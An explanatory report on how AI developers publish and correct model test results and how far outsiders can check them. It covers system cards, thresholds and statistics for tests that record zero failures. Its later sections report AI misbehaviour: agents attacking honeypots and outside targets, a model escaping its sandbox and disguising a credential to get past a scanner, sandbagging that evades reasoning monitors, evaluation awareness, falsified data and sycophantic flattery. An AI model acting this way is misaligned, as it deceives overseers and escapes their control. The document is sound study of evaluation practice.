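# How AI developers describe the testing and correction of their models, and how far outsiders can check it

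## What AI developers publish about testing and correcting models

AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train and release large AI models. Many publish documents that describe how they tested a new model, what risks they found and what they did about them. Outsiders can test a model themselves once it is on sale, but they depend largely on the developer's account of what happened before then. The developer chooses and runs most of the pre-release tests and writes up the results.

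### From training to release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, describes two stages of training. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a very large collection of text from the internet. It then trained the model further on human judgements, so that it would produce the kind of answer people had preferred. Developers call this later stage post-training and use it to shape how a model behaves.

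OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and spent the following months testing and adjusting it. More than 50 outside experts helped, many of them by trying to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red teaming. OpenAI also built automatic tests for content such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, and ran them on successive checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). To correct the problems it found, it removed some material from the training data, trained the model to refuse certain requests, and set up classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to watch for misuse. Developers use the word safeguards for measures like these classifiers, which work outside the model to limit the harm from its use.

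Anthropic continues to correct its models after release. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, its model card from March 2024, describes automated systems that look for violations of the company's rules as they occur. When a message is flagged, the model is told to answer more cautiously. If the violation is severe, the model does not answer, and users who repeatedly break the rules may lose access. Anthropic also replaces its models from time to time with versions hardened against newly found weaknesses.

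Developers can release a model in stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company reviewed an early version of the model for 24 hours before opening it to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. It published the card on 7 April and made the model available only to a limited set of partners working on cyber defence.

A developer can make public claims about a model's training data, a particular version's score on a particular test, the effect of a correction, the reasons for releasing the model, and any failures found afterwards. The version tested matters a good deal. Anthropic reports results for the final version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards unless it states otherwise, but it tested for some dangerous abilities using a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards.

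### The kinds of document

Developers spread these claims over six kinds of document. The developer writes all six, sometimes with contributions from outside testers.

| Document | What it contains | When it appears | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limits | With the model | Users, customers, policymakers |
| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards for the model and the product around it | With the model | The same, and safety researchers |
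| Safety framework | Which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, and what it will do if it finds them | Ahead of the models it governs, with later revisions | Governments, researchers, the developer's own staff |
| Risk report | An argument about the risks of the developer's models and the measures against them | Periodically | Governments, researchers, the public |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Before a decision to use the system | Whoever must approve the decision |
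| Postmortem | An account of a failure, its cause and the repair | After the failure | Users and customers |

Most of these developed from the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that a released model should come with a record of one to two pages. Most of the group worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned about bias. As a graduate student, Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Such faults had been discovered only after the models were in use and had harmed people.

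The proposed card had nine sections, running from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. The central part was test results for separate groups of people, so that a good average could not hide a poor result for, say, older women. The two worked examples covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments, both far narrower than a modern chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues hoped for a wide readership, including engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions.

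They also accepted that describing the training data might not be possible in practice, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), they recognised that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the person who writes it.

When Meta introduced system cards in February 2022, it argued that a product often combines several models with other software, so a reader may learn little about what the product does from a description of one model. The US telecommunications agency NTIA recounts this argument in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta's example was an image classifier, which can be used either to flag harmful posts or to recommend content. OpenAI then used the name for documents on its image generator DALL·E 2, whose card it links to in the *DALL·E 3 System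 Card*, and later on GPT-4. OpenAI explained that the GPT-4 card covers use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. The terms "model card" and "system card" have since become less distinct. Anthropic, for example, called its main release document a model card in 2024 and a system card in 2026.

Until mid-2023, publication was a custom that each company followed in its own way. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to publish a report for every significant new public release. Each report should include safety evaluations, important limits on performance, effects on risks such as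 unfair bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

The companies' promise to publish reports applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies could also withhold results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. The White House text contains no procedure for checking the reports and no penalty for failing to publish one.

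The following year, many developers promised to publish safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024 the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it had announced jointly with South Korea. Sixteen organisations had signed, according to the copy in AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI policy documents, and others had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

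This goes further than the 2023 promise because others can hold a company to a threshold it has stated in advance. The signatories also said it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But they made an exception for sensitive commercial information, and they promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging whether a company follows its own framework. Several legislatures have since made parts of these promises legally binding.

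Anthropic had a framework before Seoul, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the third version of that policy defines the current role of risk reports. A system card describes one or a few models at release, while a risk report covers the company's models and protective measures together. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its latest risk report, it must publicly explain how the new model changes the analysis. For Mythos Preview, it discussed the change in the system card and also issued a separate document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

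Anthropic's estimates of the risk from its models are judgements, and they have changed over time. In April 2026 it rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, as "very low" but higher than for earlier models. Its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a higher estimate of "low", and referred to its August risk report and to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

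AI developers borrowed the other two forms, safety cases and postmortems, from older fields. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long written safety cases for regulators. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon. The writer divides the claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which evidence the conclusion depends on. Postmortems come from software companies, which write them after an outage or a serious bug. Unlike the other five documents, they start from an admitted failure, and they are often where a developer explains in most detail how a correction worked.

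### How the documents have grown

In June 2024 Anthropic introduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which has six pages of text, including one on safety, and two pages of references. Anthropic had tested whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, hack into systems or work autonomously. It reported in a single paragraph, without figures, that the model had not exceeded the company's safety thresholds.

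The contents list of the Mythos Preview card, published less than two years later, runs to page 245. About 90 pages assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). This assessment covers the model's conduct during training, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

The comparison somewhat overstates the growth because the 2024 text was a supplement to the longer Claude 3 card. Anthropic had also concluded that the new model was not enough of an advance to require its full set of evaluations. Still, readers can examine individual tests in the 2026 card, while the 2024 addendum gave them only the company's conclusion. A longer document is not necessarily more complete, and several research groups now score completeness item by item.

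### Disclosed, accurate, checked

A developer might publish the claim that "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests". Readers can ask whether the developer has disclosed how the model handles such requests, whether the disclosure is accurate, and whether anyone able to find it false has checked it. A good answer to one question does not settle the others.

A refusal percentage alone discloses little. A reader would also want to know which requests the developer used and how many, which version of the model answered them, whether outside filters were on, and what counted as a refusal. Even an accurate percentage could give readers a poor idea of the model if the developer also ran a harder test, with long conversations instead of single questions, saw the rate fall to 80%, and left that result out.

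This kind of omission is hard for outsiders to interpret. NTIA gives the example of Meta, which listed the sources of LLaMA's training data with percentages, but described Llama 2's training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The second description may be accurate, but readers cannot tell whether Meta chose to withhold the missing detail or whether its absence reflects some difference in the model.

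A published figure can be inaccurate because the developer miscounted, or because it counted correctly but described the result too broadly. If a model refused 990 of 1,000 requests written in English, a 99% refusal rate is correct for those requests but may be wrong for requests in Hindi. A figure can also stop being accurate when a developer changes a model but keeps its name. Anthropic reported in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly refused 96.4% of the toxic prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In an October addendum to the Claude 3 card, Anthropic gave 89.2% for an upgraded model that was still called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade did improve on another measure, as wrongful refusals of harmless WildChat prompts fell from 11.0% to 5.3%. Anthropic disclosed all four numbers, but anyone still quoting the June figure for toxic prompts would have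 been wrong about the newer model.

Some descriptions of safeguards are also broadly worded. Three days after publishing its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised a passage to make clear that it had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system. Few readers outside the company could have noticed that the original wording was too broad.

How well an outsider can check the 99% figure depends on what she can see. A member of the public who can send the model messages and read its answers has black-box access. If she sends 100 harmful requests and the model complies with 20, she has good evidence that it does not refuse 99% of harmful requests in general. She has not shown that the developer miscounted, because its requests may have differed from hers. To show that, she would need the original requests, the model's answers, the rules for grading them and the freedom to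 publish her findings. A newspaper that repeats the figure, or a consultant who reads only the developer's summary, has not tested the claim.

The changelog of the Mythos Preview card includes two small corrections that Anthropic made one day after publication. Anthropic revised its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model, to match the latest version of the group's report. Eleos could have caught that discrepancy by comparing the card with its own report. Anthropic also removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A reader would have needed the original transcript to catch that error.

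## How a published test result is produced

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with its most capable general release so far. The card reports two scores, 63.33% and 90.00%, for one test of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI treats 80% as the level of concern, and only the second score is above it. Both scores come from the same answers, scored differently. The scoring method was one of several choices OpenAI made between identifying a possible harm and releasing the model.

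### From a feared harm to a score

The harm in this case is a biological attack by someone with little training. Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI cannot stage such an attack, so it assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially "tacit knowledge", which scientists pick up through practice and rarely write down. It then tests whether the model has this knowledge. OpenAI explains this reasoning in the card, so a biologist who thinks the real obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials, can discount the result.

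OpenAI wrote the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 multiple-choice questions covering five stages of making a biological weapon. Each question has four answers to choose from, so guessing would score about 25%. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. OpenAI has not published the questions, which keeps them out of training data but prevents readers from judging how difficult or relevant they are.

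Results from a cybersecurity test show why developers keep questions private. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra succeeded on 31.5% of them. Memory may not explain the whole gap between the two scores, because ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress.

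The choice of tasks can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It produced one set of biology prompts with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was bound to do badly. Sol refused only 5.8% of these prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training.

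Readers also need to know which checkpoint answered the questions. In describing the biology test, OpenAI refers only to "Astra". Elsewhere in the card it is more specific: Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, received "a near-final, representative version". If the developer trained the model further after a test, the score belongs to a slightly different model from the one on sale. A reader would need the checkpoint's name and date, and ideally a repeat of the test on the released version. (Proving which version is actually running is a separate problem.)

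A released model may come in more than one form. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and gives Fable extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal rate measured on Fable would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on Mythos.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training. OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of methods "where relevant", and that all its capability scores are lower bounds because more elicitation might reveal more ability. It does not say which methods it used on the 60 questions.

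Elicitation can take a lot of time and computing power. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a widely used browser, it let the model work with up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own tests and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and conditions differed, so elicitation may not explain the different results, but a reader who had only Irregular's result would have been more reassured about the model.

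A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. A multiple-choice test needs little of it, but when a test has the model act on a computer, the harness can change the result considerably. OpenAI placed its models in simulated offices and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments. Sol caused them in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, more than a fivefold difference. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%, less than a threefold difference. The first comparison may be more useful to someone studying the models themselves, but the second is probably more relevant to customers, because they get the policy by default.

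Astra has two biology scores because of its safeguards. OpenAI trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and it refused or sidestepped many of the test questions. OpenAI counts these as wrong in the lower score and as right in the higher one. The percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions out of 60, so Astra withheld a full answer on about 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

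OpenAI chose cautiously by assuming that Astra could have correctly answered every question it refused. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, would be more direct. OpenAI did this for its tests of more advanced biological abilities but describes no such run for these 60 questions. The sample is also small, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way.

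### Setting the threshold and deciding on release

OpenAI set its 80% threshold by taking the most common answer to each question from a group of experts and calculating the share that were correct. For its other three tests of laboratory skill, it used the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of their peers. One of these thresholds came from only 12 experts, so it depends heavily on the scores of two or three people.

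Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests. On the fourth, about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 45.37% even with refusals counted as correct, below the 54% threshold. OpenAI also suspected that two of the tests Astra passed were saturated, meaning models now score too high for the results to be informative. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The card contains no rule for how many tests a model must pass to receive the rating, so the rating is a judgement informed by the scores.

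Judgement matters more for the next category, Critical, which covers models that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, and wrote that setting a threshold for each new one was difficult. It set these thresholds using internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a statistical baseline. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. It came closest when predicting how well altered virus shells would package, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Readers would want to know how much the experts disagreed, and whether OpenAI fixed the thresholds before it saw the scores.

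Developers can also change a threshold by rewording it. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi criticised Anthropic for rewording one biological threshold. The old wording referred to significant help for attackers in general, while the new wording refers to replacing scarce human expertise, which is harder for a model to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card.

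OpenAI could release Astra with a High rating only if it had sufficient safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations automatically and banning users who seek dangerous help. OpenAI's staff described the safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were good enough. In cybersecurity, where Astra reached Critical, OpenAI announced before the release that it would initially give only a group of testers access to the most advanced abilities.

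The public card only summarizes the Safeguards Report, because some details could help attackers. Readers can follow how OpenAI arrived at the High rating, but they have much less information for judging whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### When a test finds no failures

Tests for misbehaviour often record zero cases. OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. For the test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a honeypot, an easier target that contained a prize but lay outside the assignment. It ran the test without its cybersecurity safeguards. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never attacked it.

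A test with no failures is more reassuring the more trials it includes. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%, which would still allow up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. For any reasonably large number of trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

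OpenAI's written account of the honeypot test does not give the number of trials, but readers can estimate a minimum. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of honeypot cases. Even if this happened only once, a rate that rounds to 0.2% implies more than 400 trials. If the attack result comes from the same trials, the 3/*n* rule puts the true rate of attacks below about 0.75%.

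On 29 September, OpenAI added results for "dots", continuously running agents powered by Astra, and this time included the counts. The limits in the last column are calculated from those counts.

| Test | Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes of 500 emails, 166 of them attacks | 100 mailboxes | 3% of mailboxes |
| Single attack emails, refined after each attempt | 2,638 attempts | 0.1% of attempts |
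| Tasks with misleading hints | 151 tasks | 2% of tasks |
| Tasks in which the agent's permissions changed partway | 17 tasks | 16% of tasks |

OpenAI reports the result for misleading hints as "0.00%", but 151 tasks are too few to support that precision. Counting the mailbox test's 16,600 attack emails instead of its 100 mailboxes overstates the evidence, because the agent handled all the emails in a mailbox in a single run, so they were not independent trials. The refined emails were not independent either, since they came from 100 chains of related attempts, and the true limit for them may be higher than 0.1%.

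The rule also applies only to situations like those in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI warns that its honeypot test covers only two planted services and provides little evidence about other tasks. Thousands more trials with the same honeypot might never have revealed the behaviour that AISI found.

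### Models that recognise a test

AISI also noticed that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. This makes the 12% hard to interpret, since Astra may have attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. But AISI noted that during real security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated.

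A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Researchers usually measure this awareness by searching the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research ran Astra through six staged scenarios over three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. At the "xhigh" reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At "max", the other high reasoning setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

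Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's scenarios. In one scenario, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had little time.

OpenAI built its test from real work to make it harder for the models to recognise as a test. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. For each one, it kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitoring program then searched these turns for misbehaviour and graded its severity. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as serious.

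The simulation was only partly convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which were not tests. OpenAI also used a model to try to distinguish the real conversations from the reconstructed ones. It picked Astra's reconstruction as the real one 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reasonable evidence that Astra's better behaviour was not just a response to being tested.

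A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of whether it noticed a test if models can notice one without writing so. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of test awareness, which it did not always put into words. Astra also has unusual control over what it writes. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, Astra complied 60.9% of the time in reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

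In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all. Figures for awareness are therefore best read as minimums. A lower figure for a newer model could mean that it is less suspicious, or only that it writes less down.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

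OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, and the experiment does not show that Astra would do it unprompted. Still, the possibility casts doubt on the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology, because that finding depends on low scores. It does not cast doubt on the High rating, since a model cannot easily fake a high score.

### Results that readers do not see

Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described several tests without giving their results, as thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, which was about 150 pages long, also left out the results of tests it described in several places. Readers can notice a missing result only if the card mentions the test.

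Some of OpenAI's practices reduce this problem. Where it had biology scores for both Astra and a helpful-only version, its summary table used whichever was closer to the Critical threshold, which prevented it from picking the more reassuring number. It also reported two biology tests one last time before retiring them, and explained what was wrong with them. In one, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many correct answers there were. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true", a flaw nobody could have discovered from the scores.

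OpenAI also keeps a public list of changes to the card. It corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly. It also removed a chart, which it said was confusing, from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded. Readers can't tell from the current card whether the chart was confusing or just unflattering, because the chart is no longer there.

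In May 2025 OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website where it posts test results on harmful content, jailbreaks and other topics. OpenAI can update these results between system cards, which helps when a model changes after release, but it still decides which tests appear there.

### Standards for reporting tests

Several groups have tried to specify what a reader should be told. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in documents such as system cards. Its requirements fall under six headings:

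- **Threat relevance:** what ability the test measures, how it relates to a specific harm, and what score would cause concern.
- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, who wrote them, and how the answers are graded.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and what it did to bring out the model's ability.
- **Model performance:** the scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
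- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, and who they were.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded and how the result affected its decisions.

OpenAI explains the threat, the construction of the 60-question test and the interpretation of the result well. It gives less detail about elicitation, as discussed above, and about the baseline. It gives the number of experts behind the baselines for its three other tests of laboratory skill (36, 19 and 12), but not for this one.

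STREAM covers one area of risk and relies on developers to supply the information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover AI tests in general and to fill in much of the record automatically. Reuel, Chim and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on how to test AI systems and sorted the 730 recommendations they found into five stages. The design stage covers what a test is meant to measure and whether it does. The second stage, before the test is run, covers scoring rules, baselines and the risk that a model has already seen the questions. The other three cover the run itself; later access to the data and maintenance of the test; and publication.

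Their system then gathers published results from existing databases. For each score, it shows whether settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same score agree. It also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on one part of a particular 500-question version.

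Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt format or the maximum length of an answer, was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The documentation for the typical test contained only 10.7% of the items the system looks for. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second result to compare it with.

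These figures describe public databases of test scores, most of which have little to do with dangerous abilities, and a setting missing from a database may still appear in the developer's own system card. The figures are therefore better evidence about reporting in general than about the Astra card. The system also records only what has been published. It does not cover decisions made before and during a test, such as trial runs and commitments to a fixed plan. Reuel and colleagues leave those to other tools such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see any results. Preregistration would make it much harder for a developer to drop an unwelcome result unnoticed.

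## What developers disclose when they correct a model

When testing or use reveals a fault in a model, the developer can train the model further, add safeguards, or roll back to an earlier version. It can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, which users normally do not see. It can pause testing, training or use while it looks for the cause, or decide not to release the model. Outsiders can observe some of these corrections much more easily than others.

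| Correction | What the developer usually publishes | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | The aim of the training, sometimes with a new test score | Answers to the same prompts before and after, and to new prompts of the same kind |
| Changed system prompt | A short notice, occasionally the prompt itself | The published prompt, or one that users coax out of the model, and any change in its answers |
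| Added safeguards | What they look for, without details that would help attackers | Whether attacks that used to work now fail |
| Rollback | The date and the reason | Whether the model's answers again resemble those saved from the earlier version |
| Pause | The reason and sometimes the length | Very little without access to staff or internal records |
| No release | The reason, if anything | That the model is not on sale |

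An outsider can confirm most of these repairs only if they recorded the fault before the developer fixed it. Someone who starts testing afterwards can find out how the model behaves now, but not whether it has improved. Testers who work with the developer are better placed to check repairs, particularly those to safeguards. Anthropic credits American and British government testers with materially improving the security of its systems.

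### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, during which different users might have been talking to different models.

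OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It listed some planned repairs but did not describe how it had tested the update. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which reminded him of a good postmortem of an outage.

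According to the second account, OpenAI's review before a release included automated tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and personality. Experienced staff also talked to each new model to see whether it felt right, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing version. For this update, the automated test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model.

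None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had not made their work part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

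OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared, and outsiders lacked the data to try.

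Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or the restored one. Users could roughly confirm the rollback by repeating prompts that had produced flattery, but they had no similar way to check the changes to OpenAI's release process. For example, OpenAI promised to block a release over problems such as deception or a poor personality, even if user trials went well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare the company's statements with its observed actions, but outsiders would rarely know that OpenAI had blocked an update.

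### Faults in the software around a model

A chatbot's answers can get worse even if nobody has retrained the model. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse since August. One fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's English answers. The third involved a compiler, which translates code for the chips, and interfered with how the system picked the next word.

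Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the changes that had caused the other faults and added tests for stray characters. It admitted that its existing tests had missed the decline users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules had also made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations behind the complaints. Users could easily notice if the stray characters stopped. The routing repair was harder for them to confirm because most requests had never been affected, so a good answer was little evidence that the repair had worked.

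xAI has twice blamed problems with Grok, its chatbot that answers users on the social network X, on the instructions Grok was given. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI, someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. The company promised to have changes to the prompt reviewed and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

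In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code that ran before requests reached the model. The update was active for 16 hours and had added old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company removed the code and published a new system prompt.

Because xAI had published Grok's prompts, outsiders could see in July that it had deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But outsiders cannot tell from a published prompt whether the model also receives other instructions, and xAI said that other instructions had caused the July posts. xAI did not publish a measurement of Grok's behaviour before and after the repair in either case.

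### An internal model that left its sandbox

By 2026 developers were reporting faults in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns an unreleased model that some staff were using. In one test, the model had to find a faster way of training a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It instead followed the exercise's public instructions, which were to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its work.

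In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, which kept the full credential hidden from the scanner.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task instead of one action at a time, and can stop the work and alert the user. To check the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were all rated low in severity.

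This is a sensible way to test a repair, but OpenAI does not give the number of situations or the share of actions caught before and after. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily misbehave again in each replay, so some replays may not have tested the safeguards. The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

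Outsiders could confirm the GitHub fault because other people in the contest saw the post before OpenAI closed it. Six later record entries also cite the post. OpenAI mentions no outside check of the repair. It reported seeing no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but that report covers only limited internal use of one model. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month, during an evaluation run with reduced safeguards.

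### Notes telling an agent to hide mistakes

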